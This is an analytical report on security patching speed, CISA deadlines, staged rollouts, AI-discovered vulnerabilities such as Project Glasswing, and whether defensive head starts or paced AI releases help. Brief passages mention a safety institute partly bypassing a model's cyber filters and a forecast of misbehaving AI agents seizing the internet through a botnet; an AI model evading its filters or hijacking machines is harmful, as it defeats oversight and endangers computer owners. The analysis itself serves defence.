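Makers often send an automatic update to a small group of machines first. They compare crash reports from those machines with reports from the rest, and stop if the update seems to cause trouble. If a maker updates 1% of machines immediately, 10% by the end of the first day, 50% after three days and all of them after seven, the average machine waits 4.8 days. That is far shorter than the delays in most of the studies above.

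The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If an update crashes a proportion p of machines, the chance of at least one crash among n machines is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A fault that affects one machine in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in a group of about 3,000. If it affects one in 10,000, the group needs about 30,000 machines for the same chance. In practice the maker needs more than one crash to recognize a fault, because machines also crash for other reasons. But a few machines are enough to catch an update that crashes nearly every machine that installs it.

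Releasing a patch in stages lets attackers get it on the first day and study it while 99% of machines are still vulnerable. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker can shorten the stages from days to hours and still catch the worst faults in the patch.

### Legal deadlines

CISA's 2021 directive gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix older ones. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. CISA justified the focus on these flaws by noting that attackers used 42% of them on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. An agency that always met the two-week deadline would still have been too late for many first attacks.

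The best evidence that the directive worked is a CISA comparison reported by SecurityWeek. The number of KEV flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at local governments and critical infrastructure operators, which the directive did not bind. If federal agencies would have improved only as much as the others without the directive, it reduced their remaining long exposures by about 60%, from 69% of the original number to 28%.

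The assumption is generous, because CISA was evaluating its own policy and federal agencies differ from local governments in their budgets and staff. But the catalogue may also have helped organisations without a deadline, in which case the comparison understates its total effect.

Bitsight's data suggest that organisations pay attention to CISA's KEV list. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* reports that organisations both inside and outside the federal government fixed listed flaws faster. Part of the difference may arise because CISA lists only flaws that have a remedy, while some of the unlisted flaws may have had none. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* adds that organisations fixed critical KEV flaws 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws, but fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or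 not they were listed, so a listing seems to do little for a flaw that doesn't already look urgent.

#### Directive 26-04

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the 2021 rules with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines according to four questions:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
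- Does the attack give total or only partial control of the machine?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for each flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. The table shows eight of the 16 possible combinations of the four answers, based on Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

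| Machine exposed | In KEV | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total or partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

(The two accounts disagree about KEV flaws that give total control of an unexposed machine through an attack that can't be automated. Tenable puts them in the three-day group and SecurityWeek doesn't.)

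An agency's deadline moves later if it takes a machine off the internet, and earlier if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. The extra time rewards the agency for taking the fastest protective step available.

In the most serious cases, agencies also have to check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because installing it doesn't remove an intruder. Patching too quickly can destroy evidence, since restarting a machine erases its memory and any traces of an attack there. CISA tells agencies to collect that evidence before they patch, according to a summary of its guidance on the law blog Inside Privacy. They should do both within 24 hours of the listing and finish a report on any intrusion within 72 hours.

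The three-day limit is realistic only because it applies to so few vulnerability instances. According to Tenable, CISA found that 1% of instances at one large agency fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. In the Qualys data, 68% of KEV instances were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw.

No compliance figures exist yet. Agencies must follow the new timelines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP also brought forward its own deadline for cloud companies from June 2027 to the same day. Companies that still don't follow its rules after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification, and with it their federal customers. That is a much stronger incentive than the reporting duty in the 2021 directive.

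CISA was already setting very short deadlines before then. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order that left agencies two days. The patch for PHP2Shell had been out for eight days by that Thursday, so a short deadline counted from CISA's order can still allow more than a week of exposure.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

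Many serious flaws are memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory set aside for a task, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors by checking the code before it runs, and stop the program if it still attempts an out-of-bounds access. Programmers can switch the checks off for small sections, so some errors still get through.

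In Android, Google's phone operating system, memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, according to figures that Lbath and colleagues cite. Google reported in *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) that the annual number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common.

Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and left most of the old code alone. This worked because new code has more flaws, since people have had less time to find and fix them. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) estimates that new code has three to seven times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. If a company stops adding memory errors, the total therefore falls within a few years, even if it doesn't rewrite all its old code.

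Old code may not remain the smaller problem, because reports of severe, decade-old flaws surged in 2026. Memory errors also go undetected for a long time. In the open-source projects that Li and Paxson studied, the median buffer overflow, a common memory error, was 781 days old when developers fixed it, longer than for any other common type of flaw. AI might make it cheaper to convert old C programs to safe Rust, but the conversions that Lbath and colleagues found covered at most a few thousand lines each.

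Another approach is to limit what an attacker can reach. In experiments, researchers removed 50–85% of the attackable code in the Linux kernel by leaving out features a particular machine didn't need. Chrome's makers separated websites from one another inside the browser, so a malicious site that takes over its own part can't easily read other sites' data. Reports of flaws that let one site read another's data then fell from nine to two in six months, though those numbers are too small to measure the effect precisely.

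None of this helps a machine that already runs vulnerable software, whose owner still has to install the new version.

### Blocking attacks before the patch

A filter at the edge of a network can protect a server while its owner tests the patch. It compares each incoming request with known attack patterns and drops any request that matches. Operators don't have to restart the server, and a company such as Cloudflare can protect all its customers within minutes by adding one rule.

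The best available figure is still from the telescope study by Pauley and colleagues, where existing filter rules would have stopped 95% of attack traffic, with the limits already described. Attackers can also avoid the filter by rewording a request so it doesn't match the pattern, or by attacking from inside the network, where traffic doesn't pass through the filter.

FedRAMP accepts this kind of protection. If a cloud company keeps attackers from reaching a flaw from the internet or from automating the attack, it may not have to remove the flaw completely. The risk is that the temporary filter becomes permanent and someone later changes it, making the flaw exploitable again.

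### Patches written by AI

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams' systems had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11.

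Maintainers have since accepted many AI-written patches for real flaws, including 69% of those from Patch the Planet, according to Lbath and colleagues. The backlog described earlier suggests that most of the rest were still waiting for a decision. Users later reversed 0.53% of the fixes that OpenAI's Defense Factory made for partner organisations. Open-weight models are catching up here as well. In a test on real vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81–84% for two OpenAI models.

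AI-written patches will probably shorten exposure much less than these results suggest, because writing the code was seldom the slow step. Li and Paxson found that the median security fix changed only seven lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and 70% of security fixes changed a single file. Someone still has to decide whether the report is correct, check that the patch removes the cause, test it in every supported version and publish a release. Operators then have to install it. Even if AI cut the time to write a patch to 45 minutes, most of those steps would take as long as before.

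Ubuntu's users waited more than a year for one OpenSSH fix to be backported, or adapted to an older version of the software. AI agents might remove delays of months if distributors could use them routinely. Linux kernel maintainers merged every backport submitted by one such agent, PortGPT.

AI can also help check patches. In one test, a model's judgement of whether a patch was correct agreed with a careful human reading 85% of the time. A project could use such a model to sort patches, but would still want a person to read the ones that touch important code.

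### How often patches are faulty

A faster process gives people less time to notice mistakes. Li and Paxson looked for later corrections to the fixes for about 3,000 open-source vulnerabilities, and read a random sample of 50 cases in which developers had returned to the same flaw more than a day later. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes did not fully remove the flaw and about 5% broke something else. The true rates are probably higher, because the method missed corrections that didn't mention the original fix.

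Developers took a median of 33 days to correct a patch that had broken something, and about six months to complete one that had left part of the flaw in place. A system with an incomplete patch appears as fixed in a survival curve, although an attacker may still be able to get in.

Many of the errors behind the 5% rate affect features that few people use, and a distributor's tests may catch others before release, so the rate isn't an operator's chance of an outage. The Defense Factory's 0.53% isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because it counts only fixes that somebody reversed.

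### When an update causes the outage

The best-known example of instant rollout is CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024, which wasn't a patch for a vulnerability. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files describing new attack methods. The file sent that day made the software look for 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

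CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. A crashed computer often couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike needed ten days to get about 99% of its Windows customers' software running again.

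Customers could already delay new versions of the program, but that setting didn't cover the data files, so customers who used it received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. Because the file crashed most machines that loaded it, releasing it first to a few hundred computers would have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike later introduced staged rollout for these files.

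Cloudflare had a similar failure while protecting customers from React2Shell. Its report, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, explains that engineers were changing the filter so that it could inspect larger requests. They made that change gradually, but then switched off an internal testing tool through a system that updates every server at once. This triggered an old programming error, rather than a fault in the filter rules themselves, and for about 25 minutes customers accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic had errors.

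A series of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 raised the suspicion that hurried patching was to blame. Failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but that explanation does not cover the other outages. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

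One outage doesn't show that faster patching has made failures more common. To test that, researchers would need to know how many patches organisations installed in 2026 and in earlier years, and how many of those patches caused failures.

### Waiting for others to find a bad patch

An operator who waits a few days can let other people discover a faulty patch, but attackers have those days too. A simple model shows when it pays to wait. The expected cost of waiting t days is

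cost(t) = qD × e^(−t/τ) + aBt

Here q is the chance that the patch has a fault that would harm this operator, and D is the damage it would do. The constant τ describes how quickly others find faults, so after τ days about 37% remain undiscovered. The daily chance of a break-in through the flaw is a, and a break-in costs B. The best waiting time is

t = τ × ln(qD/(aBτ))

If aBτ is larger than qD, the operator should install the patch at once.

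Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, a break-in would cost $2 million, and τ is two days.

| Daily chance of a break-in through the flaw | Best time to install the patch |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | After about 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | After about 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | At once |

The numbers are invented, but they show why one waiting period can't suit every flaw. Most flaws are never attacked, so an operator can usually wait a week before patching an internal machine. For an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are already using, even one day's delay can do more harm than the average bad patch. Directive 26-04 makes a similar distinction, although its deadlines are only upper limits.

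Waiting is also much less useful if faults take a long time to appear. In Li and Paxson's sample, developers took a median of 33 days to correct a harmful patch. If half of all faults stayed hidden that long, the best wait in the first row would drop from six days to about two. Users may notice a fault well before developers correct it, so the best wait is probably between those two figures. A short wait mainly protects against obvious failures, such as a crash on startup, and does almost nothing about an incomplete patch.

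*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) tried to calculate the best delay before installing a patch by comparing how often vendors withdrew or corrected patches with how soon attacks began. It suggested waiting 10 or 30 days after a patch's release. If attackers can now build an exploit within hours, those delays are too long for an exposed machine with a flaw they want to use.

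If all operators wait a week before installing a faulty patch, nobody finds the faults during that week, and they all install it on the eighth day. Staged rollout solves this by having some machines go first, chosen at random or from volunteers. A large company can do the same with its own computers. A small company with a single server has no test group, so it depends on the maker to have tried the patch on other people's machines.

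## Whether strengthening defenders first works

Automatic updates, deadlines and safer languages each help particular defenders. Defensive acceleration is the broader policy of speeding up protective technology so that it stays ahead of harmful uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), under the name "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

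Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the newer term, defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and shortened it to d/acc. He argued that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that people live more safely and freely where defence is easier. Cybersecurity was one of the fields he wanted to speed up. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he accepted that speeding up defence might be too slow if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that wasn't enough, favoured a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Buterin is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, but he doesn't treat it as a full substitute for delay.

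In cybersecurity, the argument depends on five premises:

1. Defenders get a new tool before most attackers do.
2. They use it to find the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
3. Makers fix those flaws.
4. Operators install the fixes before attackers catch up.
5. Few new flaws replace the old ones.

Small losses at each step compound. If defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers would find, makers fix 80% of those, and operators install 80% of the fixes in time, the head start removes only about half of the danger (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%).

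The measurements already cast doubt on two of the premises. Outside maintainers have fixed only a minority of the flaws reported to them in bulk, and operators are slow to install patches even during attacks.

### Project Glasswing

The main trial of strengthening defenders first began on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research institute IAPS, calls this a "differential access program".

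Access then widened in stages. Except for GLM 5.3, the October change and the return of the suspended models, the dates come from three 2026 Anthropic publications: *Expanding Project Glasswing*, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
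| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Claude Fable 5, but a weaker model answered requests about cybersecurity |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its unrestricted version, Mythos 5, after a US government order |
| 21 August | Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product |
| Late August | Anyone able to run GLM 5.3, whose weights Z.ai released |
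| 6 October | Security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access |

Fable 5 was generally available from June, but it didn't give attackers much new help. In Anthropic's tests, the model's filters stopped it from making any progress on offensive tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made some headway towards bypassing them in a short trial. When GLM 5.3 ended the defenders' head start in building exploits, the first partners had had Mythos Preview for more than four months. The second group, which included power, water and healthcare organisations, had had it for less than three.

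#### What the partners found and fixed

In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic didn't say in the update how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

Mozilla is the clearest success. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla could handle the extra work because it already had a system for removing duplicate reports, testing patches and adding them to the next release.

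Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They found 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them by then. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

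In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details, and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. The complaint about patches came early, because most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. But by November, only 12% of the flaws, counting all severities, had a known patch.

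Some details could be checked later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude put 91.5% of the findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but its detailed ledger listed 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which might explain part of the gap.

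Glasswing therefore supports the premise that defenders can get a tool first and use it on a large scale. It doesn't show whether the head start prevented any attacks, because nobody knows which of these flaws attackers would have found.

### Would attackers have found the same flaws?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla raised the possibility that finding and fixing a flaw could do more harm than leaving it alone. If a program has thousands of flaws, removing one barely changes the number left. If attackers were unlikely to find that flaw themselves, fixing it prevents little harm, while any attacker can use the patch to locate it.

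The benefit of publishing a fix depends heavily on rediscovery, the chance that somebody else finds the same flaw. As a rough calculation, suppose attackers would use a certain flaw if they knew about it, and have a chance x of finding it themselves during the year. If defenders leave it alone, the average machine is open to attack for x/2 of that year. If defenders publish a fix, attackers learn of the flaw at once, and in the latest Qualys data the average instance stays open for about 19% of the year after CISA's listing. Publishing the fix therefore reduces exposure in the first year only if x is above about 38%.

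This comparison leaves out later years, when a flaw left unfixed would still be on every machine, whereas a released fix would have reached most of them. It also treats all attackers alike, although a single group that secretly finds a flaw usually attacks far fewer victims than the many attackers who exploit a flaw after it is announced.

Older estimates of rediscovery are well below 38%. The RAND estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite is 5.7% a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimate 15–20% a year in *Taking Stock*. RAND studied exploits that one private group had kept for its own use, while Herr and colleagues used public bug records for products such as Chrome and Android, where more people were searching the same code.

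#### Why cheap discovery may raise rediscovery

When searching becomes easier, more people do it. If ten times as many equally skilled groups search independently, a 5.7% annual chance of discovery rises to 1 − (1 − 0.057)^10, or 44%. That would make publishing the fix worthwhile within the first year.

The number of people finding flaws has grown. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Different parties are also finding the same flaws. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as if it were already public.

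Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 listed as fixed, others had already fixed 9% of those flaws within months. Programmers may have made some of these fixes by accident while changing the code for another reason. Other people may also have found some of the remaining flaws and kept quiet.

AI could also raise rediscovery without bringing the supply of flaws closer to running out. Suppose two people each find 100 flaws in the same program and 10 are on both lists. If they searched independently, the program has roughly 100 × 100/10 = 1,000 flaws, and a larger overlap would suggest fewer. But two people who use the same AI model aren't searching independently, because they tend to find the same flaws. Their lists might share 60 flaws even if thousands remain.

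That makes a head start more useful, because defenders need to find only the flaws that attackers' tools will soon be able to find. If GLM 5.3 tends to find the same flaws that Mythos Preview found, four months of fixing could remove many of its easiest targets. The benefit would last only until attackers got a stronger model that could find other flaws.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Rescorla looked for signs that old software was running out of flaws and found no clear ones. Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found signs of this in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security reviews. Their paper, *Milk or Wine* (2006), followed OpenBSD through 15 versions and seven and a half years. About 62% of the reported flaws were already in the code when the study began, and people reported these old flaws less and less often. The decline was slow, though, and it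 took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of the old flaws they eventually reported.

OpenBSD also shows that a falling number of reports doesn't prove that few flaws remain. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. The flaw was present during most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Reviewers had been running out of flaws that they could find, but a better tool found others. Anthropic says that automated tests of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had run one faulty line five million times without catching the mistake.

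The same happened within months at Mozilla. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, and the stronger Mythos Preview then found 271 more. Any "supply" of flaws therefore depends on how people search for them. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found a similar limit for older tools that feed programs random inputs. Twice as many machines find the same flaws twice as fast, but finding linearly more new flaws takes exponentially more machines.

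#### Has the flood peaked?

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads work on its core, saw signs in early November 2026 that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a headline in The Register listed by Hendrix and Faler. Later that week, Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, predicted that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away.

The public records so far offer little support for Torvalds's view. The number of new CVE records was still rising in October, the last month that Lbath and colleagues covered. Between July and October, severe, decade-old flaws made up a share of the records with a known age that was 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in 2025. If searchers had found nearly all the flaws in old code, that share would probably fall, because most of the remaining flaws would be recent.

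Torvalds may still be right about Linux. He sees patches as they arrive, whereas a CVE record often comes later, and one project can pass its peak while the total keeps growing. Microsoft's count also fell by about a quarter from October to November, although one month proves little. Patches could also drop because reviewers have reached their limit or because the people searching have moved on to different software. A better test would be to search the same code repeatedly with the same model and see whether each new flaw takes more searching to find.

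#### New flaws don't have to stop

The argument doesn't require that few new flaws replace the old ones. Suppose programmers add *a* flaws to a product each year, and defenders find and fix a fraction *f* of the existing ones. The number of flaws then settles at *a*/*f*. With 100 new flaws a year and 10% of existing flaws fixed each year, the product has 1,000 flaws. If AI raises the share fixed to 50%, the number falls to 200. If programmers using AI also add twice as many flaws, the number still falls from 1,000 to 400.

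Each fix, though, gives operators another patch to install. Scanning a program before release spares them that work, and Rescorla's objection doesn't apply, because attackers never get a vulnerable version to study. According to Anthropic, some Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for such checks. How much this helps depends on whether the maker acts on the results. Sistany points out that a company can scan its product, record the flaws and ship it anyway.

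### When more investment favours defence

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that one side can gain even if attackers and defenders both keep improving. In Murphy and Stone's summary of the argument as it applies to software (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025), extra investment helps attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot.

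The result depends on the attacker being able to use any flaw the defender has missed, and on the system having a limited number of flaws. At first, each side finds only a few flaws, mostly different ones, so the attacker can use nearly all of those it finds. Eventually the defender finds almost every flaw, and the attacker has almost nothing left to use.

A simplified version of the model shows the turning point. A system has N flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. Makers fix everything that defenders find, and the operator has installed a share r of the fixes. The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

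1 − (1 − p(1 − rp))^N

With ten flaws, the results are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | All fixes installed | 91% installed | 65% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| 90% | 61% | 83% | 99% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 64% | 99% |

In the column with every fix installed, the attacker's chances rise and then fall, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted. The other two columns use the shares of instances that Qualys' customers had closed after CISA's listing, which were 91% after a year and 65% after four weeks. The later gains for defence are much smaller at 91% and practically disappear at 65%. If operators install fewer than half of the fixes, the attacker's chances keep rising as both sides search more.

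The model can also represent a head start for defenders. If the operator has installed every fix, raising the share of flaws defenders find from 50% to 90%, while attackers find 50%, cuts the attacker's chance of a way in from 94% to 40%. If the operator has installed only 65% of fixes, the same improvement cuts that chance only from 98% to 90%. Most of the benefit of better searching therefore goes to operators who were already good at patching.

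Real systems differ from the model in ways that help both attackers and defenders. Murphy and Stone note that software keeps changing, so the number of flaws isn't constant, and that a fix can introduce a new flaw. But some attacks need several flaws in a row, so defenders can stop them by fixing any one of the flaws. Exploit prices reflect how hard such attacks are to build. Pesoli and colleagues report that one broker offered $5–7 million for a working attack on an iPhone in 2024, but stress that a single flaw is worth far less.

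### Organisations that adopt late

Murphy and Stone mainly object that the argument assumes a defender who notices the danger and can respond in time. That describes the largest technology companies, which they call "leading-edge". "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, employ few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. In a 2025 UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

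Such neglect can be a reasonable risk. Before AI, people had to do much of the work of a break-in, and there were far fewer skilled criminals than vulnerable companies. A small manufacturer could assume that nobody would bother to attack it. Sistany cites a similar argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who describes the shortage of expert attackers as a hidden subsidy to everyone with weak software.

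Even official security certificates can depend on attacks being difficult. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products, evaluators may certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if only a very capable attacker could use them. They judge this partly by how much time and expertise an attack would take. Sistany observes that certifiers look at a product again when it changes or its certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

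Murphy and Stone predict that AI will expose these organisations by making attacks cheaper, so that small targets become worth the effort, and by making exploits faster, which leaves less time to patch. By the time an organisation reaches today's best patching speed, that speed may no longer be enough. Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to invest more only after an attack has hurt them.

Murphy and Stone predict more victims per flaw. This cannot be tested with the catalogues of exploited flaws, because they count flaws, not victims. The campaign against online shops, at about $25 per target, fits the prediction, but it is a single case.

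Late adopters get some protection from other people's work, for example when a phone maker installs updates automatically or a hosting company upgrades a shared server. Murphy and Stone accept this, but point out that many organisations also run software of their own, which nobody else will fix.

Glasswing gave the tool mainly to organisations at the other end of the range. That made sense for finding flaws, since one fix at Microsoft can protect millions of customers. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. It also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patched software into use.

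### Defence beyond patching

Defenders can also reduce their dependence on patches. In the model above, an operator who has installed 65% of the fixes faces a 99% chance of a break-in once both sides find nearly every flaw. If the attacker can reach only one of the ten flaws, the chance falls to 35% with no faster patching. Better design and isolation can limit an attacker's reach in this way, and AI may make some of that work cheaper.

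Software makers can remove code that strangers don't need to reach. Lbath and colleagues report that one company, with help from a language model, removed a fifth of the OpenSSH code that an attacker can reach before logging in. Outside attackers can no longer exploit any undiscovered flaws in that code, so defenders don't have to find them first.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that it never reads outside its own memory. A computer checks every step of the proof. Testing tries only some inputs, but a proof covers all the inputs in its scope, including those nobody has thought of. Chlipala argues that this permanently rules out a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch fixes one. Attackers with a stronger model still can't exploit flaws of that class.

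Writing such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects tried. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that language models had helped produce proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries couldn't crash. The proofs covered only inputs up to a certain size and didn't rule out other kinds of mistake, such as giving the wrong person access. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which verified systems failed mostly where they connected to unverified code. They also cite a benchmark on which models were weak at producing a program, its specification and its proof together.

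**Isolation.** An operator can separate systems so that a break-in at one doesn't spread to the others, or disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet. Government guidance recommends this for equipment that no longer gets updates. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence as weak because they found advice but no measured results.

Better design and proofs reach a system only when its owner installs the new version, so owners who are slow to update will get them last. Isolation doesn't require a new version. Most of the French supermarkets, for example, took their freezer controllers off the open internet within days.

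## How long a delay between frontier models would need to be

Owners who patch slowly would also be safer if attackers got new tools later. Pacing means deliberately spacing out the development, use or release of stronger AI models. One argument for it is that system makers and operators need time to fix the flaws a new model can find before attackers get that model or a better one. Most delays proposed so far have other purposes, so their lengths are a poor guide to how long repairs take.

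| Delay | Length | What has to wait | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government access, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners | Checking for national security risks |
| Coordinated disclosure | Often 90 days | Publishing the details of a flaw | Giving the maker time to write a patch |
| Dario Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days at first | Using a much stronger model to build the next one | Slowing AI that improves itself |
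| Anthropic's own experiment | 14 days | Using a new model to build the next one | Slowing AI that improves itself |

### Where the proposed delays come from

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. It gives the government up to 30 days to check a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", whose early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The order doesn't say how long the partners' head start should be. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and the final version sets no deadline for the government to reply to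 developers.

The only public example of such a delay so far was shorter. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The custom of waiting 90 days before disclosing a flaw applies to one flaw at a time and doesn't restrict access to any tool. People who find flaws are now shortening that period because of AI, while others cite AI's speed as a reason for longer waits between models.

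Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted the time mainly for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. The proposed limit, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

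Amodei did not derive that figure from patching data. The wait would not even keep the new model from attackers, because it restricts what the developer does with the model internally and not when the developer sells it. (Under a separate principle, the government could block a dangerous release.)

Unpatched machines still matter to Amodei's wider argument. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The size of that botnet would depend partly on how many owners had patched their computers.

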